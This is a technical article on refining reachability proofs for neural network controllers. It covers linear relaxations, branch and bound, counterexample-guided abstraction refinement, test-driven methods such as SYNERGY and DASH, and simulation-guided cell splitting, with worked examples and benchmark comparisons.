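# Using simulated failures to refine reachability proofs for neural network controllers

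## Why a reachability proof can end without an answer

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and outputs a command. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the command might be an acceleration. The plant and controller form a closed-loop system because the command changes the state, which then becomes the network's next input. Simulating this loop from a few thousand starting states can miss the one that leads to a collision. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from every permitted starting state. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, either the system can reach them or the computation was too coarse, and the set alone isn't enough to tell which. Simulated trajectories can help determine this, and can also help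 identify where a finer computation is worthwhile.

### The closed loop and its reachable set

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, model the plant by a differential equation, ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the command. The network needs time to compute, so it reads the state only at fixed sampling instants, and the plant receives the same command until the next one. Many verifiers use a discrete-time version, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as

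x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)),

where π is the network. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control benchmark that illustrates a full problem. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. In the benchmark, a car follows another, and the leader suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The starting states form a box, with the follower's speed between 30 and 30.2, the leader's position between 90 and 110, and so on for the other variables. The safety specification requires that for five seconds the gap between the cars never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The unsafe set contains every state that breaks this inequality.

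The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that trajectories from the initial box can occupy at that time. Verifiers cannot in general compute it exactly for nonlinear plants with network controllers, so they compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually somewhat larger. Starting from the initial box, they compute a set that contains every possible next state, then repeat from that set until the time horizon.

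Xiang and colleagues prove the short lemma that makes this useful: if the over-approximation does not meet the unsafe set, then neither does the reachable set inside it, and the system is safe. The lemma runs in one direction only. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out, an inconclusive check against an over-approximation does not imply that the system is unsafe. (Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal. The over-approximation must then lie entirely inside the goal set, and excess size does the same harm.)

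### Where the excess comes from

The simplest over-approximations use interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Take a system with a single state variable and the update

x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5·ReLU(x_t), with x₀ in [0, 1].

The controller in this example is ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the next state, x − 0.5·ReLU(x), equals 0.5x and its true range is [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. It puts x in [0, 1] and 0.5·ReLU(x) in [0, 0.5], so it puts their difference in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range.

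The upper end, 1, would require x = 1 and a controller output of 0 at the same time, which is impossible because the ReLU returns 1 when x = 1. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it ignores how the controller's output depends on the state. More generally, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that feeding the controller's full output range into the plant amounts to treating the controller as an adversary, so the calculation loses the controller's helpful effects.

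The excess in the bound grows with each step. After t steps, the true range in the example has shrunk to [0, 2^−t], while the interval bound has grown to [−t/2, 1]. With several state variables, the wrapping effect adds more excess. Suppose the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees at each step and the verifier encloses the result in an upright box each time. Every enclosure lengthens the side by a factor of √2, so after eight steps, when the real square is back where it started, the box is 16 times as wide. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) names this effect as the reason early attempts to chain network bounds with plant bounds so often produced rapidly compounding errors.

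Linear relaxations repair much of the damage. A relaxation replaces a nonlinear piece of the network or plant with a simpler bound, here a pair of linear functions, one below it and one above. For a ReLU whose input z lies between ℓ and u, Li and colleagues give three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the output lies above αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1, and below the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

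Only the last case loses precision. A neuron in that case is unstable, meaning that its input can take either sign within the set under study. The CROWN family of algorithms starts from the network's output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the original input that bounds the output. A linear function over a box takes its worst value at a corner, so the final number is easy to compute. Because the bound remains a function of x throughout, it preserves the link between state and command.

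In the example, when x is in [0, 1], the ReLU is stable and the relaxation is exact, so the bound is 0.5x and the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. Widening the starting set to [−1, 1] makes the neuron unstable. The upper bound on the next state is then (1 − α/2)x, which reaches its maximum of 1 − α/2 at x = 1. Choosing α = 1 gives the true maximum of 0.5, but α = 0 gives 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The quality of a relaxation can therefore depend on a free parameter such as α, and verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN spend computing time optimising it.

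Even with linear bounds, the problem remains in long loops. A real network may have hundreds of unstable neurons, each adding a little slack, and the plant also has nonlinear terms. Tightness also depends on what the verifier keeps from one step to the next. Akinwande and colleagues describe a concrete mode that reduces the set to a box after every step, which discards the correlations between variables and between times. Their symbolic mode instead keeps linear bounds in terms of the initial state. It is tighter, and they use it where the concrete mode fails.

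### Proof, confirmed failure, or neither

A verification run can end in a proof, when the over-approximation avoids the unsafe set, or in a confirmed failure, when it finds a concrete trajectory of the modelled system that violates the specification. If it produces neither, the result is inconclusive. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute inconclusive results to both searches being best-effort. If the verifier finds no proof and falsification, the search by simulation for a violating trajectory, finds no violation, the system could still be either safe or unsafe.

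In the earlier example with starting set [0, 1] and interval arithmetic, suppose states of 0.8 or more are unsafe. The computed set [−0.5, 1] overlaps the unsafe set, so the result is inconclusive, even though no real trajectory goes above 0.5. We can divide the starting set at 0.5 and bound each piece, or cell, separately.

| Starting cell | Bound on 0.5·ReLU(x) | Bound on next state | True range |
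|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] | [−0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] |

The two upper bounds, 0.5 and 0.75, are both below 0.8. Every starting state lies in one of the two cells, so a single split has turned an inconclusive result into a proof.

Branch and bound does this step systematically. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cells. It takes a cell from the list, computes a bound for it, and drops the cell if the bound does not overlap the unsafe set. Otherwise it looks for a concrete violation inside the cell and, if it finds none, splits the cell in two and returns both halves to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. Li and colleagues first run a quick search for violations, then compute bounds over the whole set in a single pass before splitting any cells. On a graphics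 processor, they can bound tens of thousands of cells at once. If time runs out while cells remain on the list, the verifier returns "unknown".

Where a cell is cut matters a lot, and Li and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing. One cuts the cell's longest edge. The other takes the latest linear bound from CROWN, a·x + b, and cuts the coordinate with the largest product of |a_i| and edge length, on the reasoning that this coordinate moves the bound most. Neither rule uses trajectories. Some verifiers also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to it separately, which makes its relaxation exact in each case.

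Suppose instead that states of 0.45 or more are unsafe. Splitting alone would then never end, because every starting state from 0.9 upwards fails. However small the cells become, at least one will have a bound that reaches 0.45. A single simulation from x = 1 lands on 0.5, which shows that the system can reach an unsafe state.

A simulated failure needs careful checking when it violates the property by only a small margin. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest for verifying networks without a plant. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown result earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rerun every submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the rerun violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps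 its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. In a closed loop, simulating the plant adds numerical integration error. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the reachability tool CORA therefore runs a reachability analysis along a failing simulation before declaring the system unsafe.

Even a failure confirmed in the model may not occur in the real machine. In the same competition, three tools proved a pendulum benchmark safe with a controller that updates at intervals. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, so it modeled the controller that way and found a starting state that leads to failure.

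On the 23 problem instances that CORA attempted in 2026, it produced 14 proofs (one of them for a reduced set of starting states), seven confirmed failures and two unknowns. One unknown, a double pendulum, resulted from CORA's imprecision, since two other tools proved the same instance after splitting. CROWN-Reach used 225 cells and took about a minute, while JuliaReach used 72 cells and took 14 minutes. The other unknown was a spacecraft docking problem. Its simulations look stable, which suggests but does not prove that the controller is sound, while CORA's computed set, in the words of the competition report, "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove that system safe only after halving the range of initial velocities, and no tool has settled the full problem.

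### What trajectories add to the bounds

Trajectories bear on an unfinished proof in three different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A real failure rules out a safety proof for any cell that contains its starting state. Splitting the cell or tightening a relaxation cannot change this, because every correct over-approximation must contain the failing trajectory. Refining such a cell is useful only if the aim is to map which starting states are safe. In the example with the limit at 0.45, the states below 0.9 are safe, and a verifier could still prove safety for cells that contain only those states.

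A near-failing trajectory is safe but has a small margin, the distance by which it stays clear of the unsafe set. The margin limits how much error a proof can tolerate. For any cell [a, b] inside [0, 1], the interval bound in the example has an upper end of b − a/2, while the true maximum is b/2. The excess is (b − a)/2, half the width of the cell. The trajectory from x = 1 ends at 0.5. If the unsafe set begins at 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the cell containing x = 1 must be narrower than 0.6, so one split was enough. If the unsafe set begins at 0.51, the margin is 0.01 and the cell must be narrower than 0.02.

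Cutting the whole starting set that finely by repeated halving takes 64 cells, but only the region near x = 1 needs the precision. A verifier that halves only the cells that fail the check finishes with seven: [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75] and so on, shrinking towards 1. The saving hardly matters in one dimension, but in six, the number of uncertain starting coordinates in ARCH-COMP's quadrotor benchmark, it determines whether the computation is feasible. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, the excess of ordinary interval bounds shrinks in proportion to cell width, while that of derivative-based bounds shrinks with the square of the width. A margin 100 times smaller therefore requires cells 100 times narrower with interval bounds and 10 times narrower with derivative-based bounds. Applied uniformly over six dimensions, this means a trillion times as many cells with interval bounds and a million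 times as many with derivative-based bounds.

The smallest margin in a sample of simulated trajectories is only an upper limit on the smallest margin in the system, so the true tolerance may be tighter than the one estimated from the sample. If the true margin is zero because trajectories come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it, halving may never finish.

A spurious counterexample is a violation that exists in the over-approximation but not in the real system. For example, the state 1 in the interval bound [−0.5, 1] is spurious because it comes from pairing x = 1 with a controller output of 0, which cannot occur together. Simulating from x = 1 reveals this, since the real system goes to 0.5. The simulated and abstract runs have the same starting state but different controller outputs, so the refinement has to restore the link between the state and the controller output.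 This comparison is the core of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a loop that checks each abstract violation and refines the over-approximation if the violation is spurious.

Near-failing trajectories and spurious counterexamples can suggest different refinements. Suppose the starting set is [−1, 1] and states below −1.2 are unsafe. The trajectory closest to failing starts at x = −1 and stays there, with a margin of 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5, so the check is inconclusive. Fine cuts around the near-failing point do not help much. Splitting at −0.9 proves the small left-hand cell safe, but the remaining cell [−0.9, 1] still has a lower bound of −1.4. The spurious counterexample is more informative because it pairs x = −1 with a ReLU output of 1, which occurs only at the opposite end of the starting set. Splitting at 0 separates the two ends and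 raises the lower bounds to −1 and −0.5, which completes the proof.

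## How software and hybrid-system verifiers learned to refine from counterexamples

The split at 0 separated two cases that the abstraction had wrongly joined. This way of refining dates from work in the 1990s on verifying digital circuits and concurrent processes.

### The loop on a twelve-state system

A model checker searches all the states of a finite system for a violation of the specification. A circuit with 500 registers can have up to 2^500 states, so verifiers merge them into far fewer abstract states and search those. Kurshan's localization reduction, an early method of this type, kept only the components closest to the specification and let every other variable take any value. If the resulting counterexample was spurious, the method restored more variables in full. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues' 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* replaced this all-or-nothing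 choice with abstractions that can keep part of the information about a variable, and automated the whole loop of abstraction, checking and refinement.

Their worked example has twelve concrete states, numbered 1 to 12, which the abstraction merges in order into four abstract states of three each. One abstract state has a transition to another if some concrete state in the first has a transition to some concrete state in the second. The system starts in state 1, 2 or 3, and states 10 to 12 are unsafe. The model checker finds a path through all four abstract states, so the check fails.

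To check whether the path is real, the verifier replays it on the concrete system. It starts with all the initial states in the first group, computes every state they can move to, keeps those in the second group, and so on along the path.

| Abstract state | Concrete states in it | States the replay reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2nd | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3rd | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
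| 4th | 10, 11, 12 | none |

The replay fails after the third group. The system can enter that group only at state 9, but the arrow to the fourth group starts at state 7. Because the abstraction merged these two states, it allowed a path to arrive at 9 and leave from 7. The refinement must therefore put 7 and 9 in different abstract states. State 8 can go with either one, because this path can't reach it or continue from it.

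Neutral states like 8 make good refinement hard. The coarsest split that separates the two sets keeps the abstract system small, but Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard. When there are no neutral states, a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. Their implementation therefore puts the neutral states on the same side as 7 and runs that algorithm, which here gives {7, 8} and {9}. This split removes the path through the four groups, because no state in the second group leads to 7 or 8, and 9 does not lead to the fourth group.

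Some counterexamples are loops. If an abstraction merges a traffic light's green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can stay at "go" forever, which violates the requirement that it always returns to red. The verifier replays a loop by unrolling it. Clarke and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed never exceeds the number of concrete states in the smallest abstract state on the loop. Without this bound, the number of rounds could in principle grow exponentially.

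When the system is finite and the specification's counterexamples are paths or loops, the procedure always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. This is because each refinement splits an abstract state, which can happen only finitely many times.

The main test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which engineers had already simplified by hand to about 10,600 lines of code with roughly 500 registers. Two leading model checkers failed on it. The new method abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a previously unknown bug. On a smaller design, a PCI bus, it cut the running time by about three quarters.

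### When the replay is itself an approximation

A hybrid system combines continuous variables with discrete modes, as when a thermostat switches a heater on and off. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) extended the refinement loop to such systems. In its running example, a car drives at constant speed along a road beside a canal, and the task is to check whether the car can end up in the canal. The road runs from x = −1 to x = 1, and the canal begins at x = −2. The car can start anywhere on the road, heading up to 45 degrees to either side. When it crosses the left edge, the controller steers right until the car is back on the road, then steers left for half as long to straighten it. The controller does the reverse at the right edge.

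The initial abstraction leaves out the differential equations. It has one abstract state for each mode, such as "left border" or "correct right", plus a separate one for the starting states. Its shortest path to the canal goes from the start through the left border.

To replay this path, the verifier has to compute the set of states in which the car can enter the left border, and then the set it can reach from there. It can compute such sets exactly for a circuit, but has to over-approximate them for most differential equations. The prototype has a coarse and a tight method for this. The coarse method searches for the trajectory from the first set that comes closest to the second. If the smallest distance is above zero, the verifier deletes the arrow between the two abstract states, and if it is zero, the verifier treats the whole second set as reachable. The coarse method is sound only if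 the optimiser finds the true minimum, because a search that stops too early could delete an arrow that the real car can follow. The tight method encloses all the trajectories in polyhedra, which takes much longer.

On the first path, the coarse method finds a distance of zero between the start and the left border, because some starting positions lie on the edge of the road. The tight method then computes which left-border states the car can enter, and the verifier splits the abstract state into a reachable part and the rest. The coarse method finds that every trajectory from the reachable part stays clear of x = −2, so the verifier deletes the arrow to the canal. Two longer paths remain, in which the car first swings across the road. The verifier refutes both in the same way, which completes the proof.

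If the over-approximated set becomes empty somewhere along a path, the path is spurious. If it never becomes empty, the path could be real, or it could have survived only because the replay over-approximates. The replay is meant to resolve an inconclusive result, but it can be inconclusive for the same reason.

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues suggest also computing an under-approximation, a set that contains only states the system can truly reach. If this set is still non-empty at the end of the path, the failure is real. The two computations may still leave some paths unsettled. When the approximations are tight, they argue, such a path is a sign that the safety margin is very thin, and engineers would do better to redesign the system than to keep refining the proof. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it doesn't establish whether the original design is safe.

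More exact sets don't always help, either. The paper borrows a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter that asks whether four rules for rewriting strings of letters can ever turn MI into MU. If the refinement uses the exact successors of each string, the loop never ends. If it instead tracks only the number of I's modulo 3, one refinement is enough to prove that MU can't be reached. The rules either double this value or leave it unchanged, so it starts at 1 for MI and can never become 0, its value for MU. However, someone has to think of counting modulo 3 first.

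Much of the saving in the experiments came from checking short pieces of a path first, since the whole path is impossible if any piece is. Replaying a short piece also requires fewer splits. This helps with loops, because splitting every abstract state along a loop creates a new counterexample that goes around the loop once before continuing.

| System | Method | Paths examined | Tight computations | Time |
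|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and canal | Tight method only | 3 | 5 | 185 s |
| Car and canal | Coarse and tight | 3 | 3 | 69 s |
| Car and canal | Short pieces first | 2 | 1 | 20 s |
| Cruise control | CheckMate, an existing tool | – | – | 728 s |
| Cruise control | Coarse and tight | 46 | 11 | 495 s |
| Cruise control | Short pieces first | 10 | 1 | 43 s |

The cruise controller has four gears, nonlinear dynamics and no neural network. Both systems are safe, so the experiments measure how quickly the method reaches a proof but not how well it confirms failures. Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues later extended the use of short pieces of counterexamples in *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments*, again because successor sets require so much computation.

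### Driving tests to the frontier

Neither version of the refinement loop runs the system from a single starting state, although doing so takes little computation and avoids many refinements on some programs. *SYNERGY* (Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which a program takes an input a, goes round a loop 1,000 times without changing a, and then reaches an error if a is zero or negative. The shortest abstract path to the error leaves the loop immediately. This path is spurious, so a CEGAR verifier separates the case where the loop counter is 0 from the others. The next path leaves after one round, and the verifier separates the case where the counter is 1. It makes about 1,000 refinements before it finds a bug that almost any test with a negative input would have revealed.

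The SYNERGY algorithm keeps a record of every concrete state that its tests have visited, alongside an abstraction of the program. Each round works as follows:

1. Find a path through the abstraction from the start to the error. If none exists, the program is safe.
2. Find the last abstract state on the path that a test has visited, and call it A. Replace the first part of the path with the route that the test took to A. Call the next abstract state on the path B. No test has visited B or anything after it on the path, and the step from A to B is the frontier.
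3. Execute the program symbolically along the test's route, treating the inputs as unknowns. This gives the conditions an input must satisfy to follow the route and then cross from A into B.
4. Pass these conditions to a theorem prover. If they have a solution, run it as a new test and record the states it visits. If it reaches the error, the failure is confirmed.
5. If they have no solution, split A into the states that have a transition into B and the states that don't.

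In the loop example, the first test might use a = 45. It runs the loop 1,000 times and stops just short of the error. Step 2 then produces a path that also runs the loop 1,000 times, because it follows the test's route. The prover only has to find an input that follows this path and passes the final check, and it might return −5. The second test uses that input and reaches the error without the verifier having split anything.

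In the twelve-state system, a test would get as far as state 9. The frontier lies between the third and fourth groups, and no test can cross it. Step 5 splits the third group into {7}, which leads to the fourth group, and {8, 9}, which does not. The CEGAR heuristic put state 8 with state 7 instead, but both splits separate 7 from 9.

For a correct program, the splits usually move backwards from the error. One example program repeatedly takes a lock, copies a counter y into x, and sometimes releases the lock and adds 1 to y. It leaves the loop when x = y, and must hold the lock at that point. A test reaches the final check but cannot get past it to the error, so the verifier splits there on whether the program holds the lock. The next frontier is one step earlier, where the condition becomes "lock not held and x = y". Before the addition, it becomes "lock not held and x = y + 1". Just after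 the copy, x equals y, so the program can never satisfy this condition, and the proof is complete.

Gulavani and colleagues compared SYNERGY with SLAM, a CEGAR-based verifier for C programs, and with an older algorithm by Lee and Yannakakis. The older algorithm also runs the program, but it refines every reachable part of the abstraction, even parts irrelevant to the error. The tests used 20 small programs with integer variables and no procedure calls, with a limit of 20 minutes per program. SYNERGY finished all 20, SLAM 14 and the Lee-Yannakakis algorithm seven. On four of the programs, SYNERGY used an extra technique for generalising conditions that the other two lacked. Without those four, the fairer totals are 16 out of 16 for SYNERGY, 14 for SLAM and seven for the Lee-Yannakakis algorithm. Of the 14 programs that SLAM finished, it was faster on nine and SYNERGY on five. On those five,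 SLAM needed 12 or 13 refinement rounds and SYNERGY between one and seven. Most of the five contain loops that run a fixed number of times.

Tests show where to split, but not always which condition to split on. For example, one short program sets x and y to 0 and then keeps adding x to y while y is at least 0. The loop never ends, but proving this requires the fact that x is never negative. Without the generalising technique, SYNERGY splits on y < 0, then y + x < 0, then y + 2x < 0, and so on forever.

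*Proofs from Tests* (Beckman, Nori and colleagues, 2008) introduced DASH, an algorithm that needs less computation per round than SYNERGY. After a split, SYNERGY calls the theorem prover again to work out which arrows remain. DASH calls it at most once per round, to look for a test. If there is none, DASH splits A using a condition ρ, which it computes directly from the program statement at the frontier. Every state in A that an execution along the route can reach must fall outside ρ, and no state outside ρ may have a transition into B. DASH can then delete the arrow to B from the part of A outside ρ without further proof. It keeps all the old arrows into both parts, including some that may be spurious, and removes those in later rounds if they matter. However, DASH needs more rounds, because the conditions move back only one step at a time.

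DASH also handles pointers, which are hard for verifiers because two pointers may refer to the same memory. A condition that mentions k memory locations can have 2^k cases, depending on which of them coincide with the location the program is changing. DASH considers only the case that arose in the test. The other cases stay together in one abstract state, and DASH never has to list them if no test enters that state. Beckman and colleagues confirmed by measurement that SLAM's running time grows exponentially with n on a family of programs with n pointers, while DASH avoids this growth.

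### Joining short simulations into a failure

SYNERGY and DASH depend on a prover that can reason about each program statement. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues need only a simulator for the method in *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems* (2014). They assume the system is probably faulty and use refinement to find the failure.

Their method divides the state space into cells and simulates short segments of fixed duration Δ, starting from random points in the initial cells. Whenever a segment ends in a new cell, the method simulates from random points in that cell too. The result is a graph of cells, and a path in it from an initial cell to an unsafe one is a candidate failure. The path isn't a real trajectory, because each segment starts at a different point from where the previous one ended. The method adds up these gaps and looks for the path with the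 smallest total. It then runs complete simulations from the first cell of each promising path. If none reaches an unsafe state, it makes the cells smaller and repeats the search, concentrating on the initial cells of the best paths.

Smaller cells make the gaps smaller. If every point in a cell lies within ε of its representative point, no gap exceeds 2ε. A path of duration T has at most T/Δ segments, so its gaps add up to at most 2Tε/Δ. On an oscillator where 1,000 random simulations found one violation, the search reduced ε from 1/4 to 1/8 and 1/16 before it found a real failing trajectory.

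The graph can miss real connections, so it is not an over-approximation, and finding no path through it proves nothing. Suppose x increases at rate 1, the segments last one second, and two of the cells are [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Only x = 1 leads from the first to the second, and random sampling has probability zero of choosing it. For connections with a positive probability p, Zutshi and colleagues calculate how many samples per cell are enough. To find such a connection with probability c requires

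K ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p),

which comes to 59 samples for p = 0.05 and c = 0.95.

The gaps can also shrink to zero without any real failure. In one constructed example, a point moves up and to the right until it reaches the line x + y = 4, where it stops permanently, and the unsafe set lies beyond the line. One segment can end just before the line and the next can start just past it, with a gap as small as we like, even though no trajectory crosses the line. This can't happen if, near the candidate path, the end of each segment depends continuously on its start.

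Zutshi and colleagues tested the method on 21 unsafe properties, most of them chosen because random simulation rarely violates them. The systems included a diesel engine, an artificial pancreas, and a quadcopter with 14 state variables. With an hour for each attempt, the method found a failure in all ten attempts on every property. S-TaLiRo, which searches over complete trajectories for the one with the smallest margin, did so for 13 properties. On one property of a navigation problem with 625 modes, S-TaLiRo succeeded in only one of ten attempts. The comparison is not quite even, since the new method ran on four processor threads and S-TaLiRo on one.

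### What changes with a neural controller

*Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2016) combined the two approaches for ordinary controllers by simulating the plant numerically and executing the controller's code symbolically. Replacing that code with a neural network breaks several assumptions behind the earlier methods.

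The most obvious loss is the finite state space. Refinement must eventually end when there are finitely many states to separate, but positions and speeds are continuous, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. Hybrid CEGAR lacks it too.

Replaying a counterexample from a single starting state takes only a simulation. But an abstract counterexample covers a whole cell of starting states, so refuting it requires computing another approximate reachable set, as in hybrid CEGAR.

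Moving from programs to neural networks hampers the frontier step most. The conditions for following a test's route through a program are usually a modest list of comparisons, but each ReLU in a network adds another. ARCH-COMP's cruise-control network has 100 neurons and makes 50 decisions in five seconds, so if all its neurons are ReLUs, one trajectory passes through 5,000 comparisons. The solver must also account for the plant's differential equation between decisions. It may well run out of time, and failing to find a test that crosses the frontier doesn't prove that none exists.

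Step 5 also needs the exact set of states that lead into B. With a network and a nonlinear plant, a verifier can at best over-approximate this set, so it splits the states into a part that may lead into B and a part that certainly doesn't. Deleting the arrow from the second part to B is still sound. But if the states that the tests reached fall in the first part, the split removes nothing.

Programs also provide good places to split abstract states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues built their initial abstraction from the conditions in the program's text, and the hybrid version used the controller's modes. A trained network has no such conditions written by an engineer. A verifier could split at the network's internal switching boundaries, but there are a great many of them and most have nothing to do with the failure. Some later methods apply the CEGAR loop to the network's neurons, and others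 keep a finite graph of abstract states for neural policies in planning problems.

Falsification carries over best to neural network controllers, because it needs only a simulator. A ReLU network's output is a continuous function of its input, so with a smooth plant, the segments tend towards a real trajectory as the gaps between them shrink. A controller that picks the highest-scoring command from a fixed list lacks this property, because a tiny change in the state can switch the command.

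Closed-loop reachability verifiers have no graph of abstract states, so when a check fails, they have no abstract path to replay and no step where the replay fails. They can still simulate trajectories from the same starting cell and compare them with the computed sets. If the set becomes much wider than the spread of the trajectories at some step, that step is a natural place to look for overapproximation, although a sample can underestimate the true spread.

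## Using simulated samples to choose which input cells to split

The simplest way to compare simulations with a computed set is to draw a box around the simulated results. Each of these results can actually occur, so any correct bounding box must contain this one. To compute a tight box, a verifier can therefore stop refining any cell whose computed result already fits inside the simulated box. Xiang and colleagues built their 2020 algorithm on this idea. Its core method bounds a network on its own, so a sample there is one evaluation of the network, not a trajectory of the closed-loop system.

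### Stopping when a cell fits inside the sampled box

The algorithm bounds the network with interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. For a neuron's upper bound, it takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. For the lower bound it does the reverse. This works for any activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the S-shaped function tanh. Xiang and colleagues prove that the excess width of the result is at most γ·w, where w is the width of the input cell and

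γ = ξ^L · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Here L is the number of layers, ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function, and ‖W_i‖ measures how much the weights of layer i can stretch their input. All of these are fixed once training ends, so the only way to reduce this limit is to use smaller cells. The algorithm decides which cells to shrink as follows:

1. Evaluate the network at N inputs, chosen at random or on a grid, and draw the smallest box that contains the outputs.
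2. Bound the output for the whole input set, and put that set on a list as the first cell.
3. Take a cell from the list. If its computed output lies inside the sampled box, keep the cell as it is.
4. Otherwise, cut the cell in two, bound the output of each half, and put both halves on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty, or when a cell that needs cutting is already narrower than a tolerance ε. The result is the union of the output boxes of all the cells.

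The samples affect only where the algorithm cuts. The final cells cover the whole input set and each has a sound bound, so the union contains every possible output even if the samples are few or badly placed. A poor sample makes the sampled box too small, and the algorithm then wastes time on cells that were already good enough. (The published pseudocode does contain a trap. It takes a cell off the list before testing its width, and if the cell is too narrow to cut, it stops without putting the cell back. An implementation has to restore that cell, or the union could miss some outputs.)

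The test network predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm's hand from the two joint angles, each between 60 and 120 degrees. An earlier method by the same group cut this square of angles into a uniform grid of 16,384 cells and took 4.43 seconds. With 1,000 samples and the same tolerance, the simulation-guided algorithm computed the same bounds in 0.14 seconds using 397 cells. It made small cells where the output came close to the edge of the sampled box and left large ones elsewhere.

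Both results also prove the arm safe. The hand had to stay between −14 and 3 horizontally and between 1 and 17 vertically, and the computed box lies 1.8 to 2.1 units inside these limits on every side. A looser box would have been enough to prove safety, but the algorithm can't exploit this because it doesn't use the unsafe set.

### Splitting the cell that reaches furthest out

Xiang and colleagues' algorithm takes the most recently added cell first, so it can work for a long time in one corner of the input set while a cell elsewhere determines the size of the overall bound. The greedy algorithm in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) instead always takes the cell whose output extends furthest beyond the sampled box. Both algorithms would end with the same cells if they ran until every cell either passed the test or reached the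 minimum width, but the order matters because users normally limit computing time.

The greedy algorithm can also aim at shapes other than a box, such as the convex hull (the shape a rubber band stretched around the samples would take) or a set of lower bounds only. In one experiment, a robot avoids another robot whose position is uncertain. It chooses the move with the best worst-case score, so it needs only a lower bound on each score. Tighter bounds let it reach its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9, still without a collision.

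An adaptive variant is meant to avoid some of the early splits. It starts from the sampled input whose output is nearest the middle of the sampled box, grows a cell around that input as long as the computed output stays inside the box, and then splits only what remains. This made little difference on a random network with 50 hidden neurons. After two seconds, the adaptive variant had 275 cells and the plain greedy algorithm had 280, with the same error. Its method for dividing the remainder also works only for networks with two inputs.

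On the robot arm, Everett and colleagues gave each method two seconds and measured error as the excess area of the computed region. Their best version had 96% less error than Xiang and colleagues' algorithm. It uses a different splitting method and replaces interval arithmetic with the linear relaxations of CROWN. Changing the splitting method alone removed 80% of the error, and adding CROWN removed about four fifths of the rest. Part of the gain from the splitting method may come from the choice of target, because the comparison measured the convex hull, while the older algorithm is designed to compute a box and stops refining a cell once it fits inside one.

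In a test on random networks, each method could compute bounds up to 100 times per network. The errors below are averages over ten networks and measure how much larger the final box is than the true one.

| Network | Bounds | No splitting | Older order | Greedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 inputs | Interval | 77.7 | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| Small, 2 inputs | CROWN | 3.29 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| Deep, 2 inputs | Interval | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
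| Deep, 2 inputs | CROWN | 242,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Small, 4 inputs | Interval | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 4.4 × 10¹³ |
| Small, 4 inputs | CROWN | 4.0 × 10⁹ | 817 | 552 |

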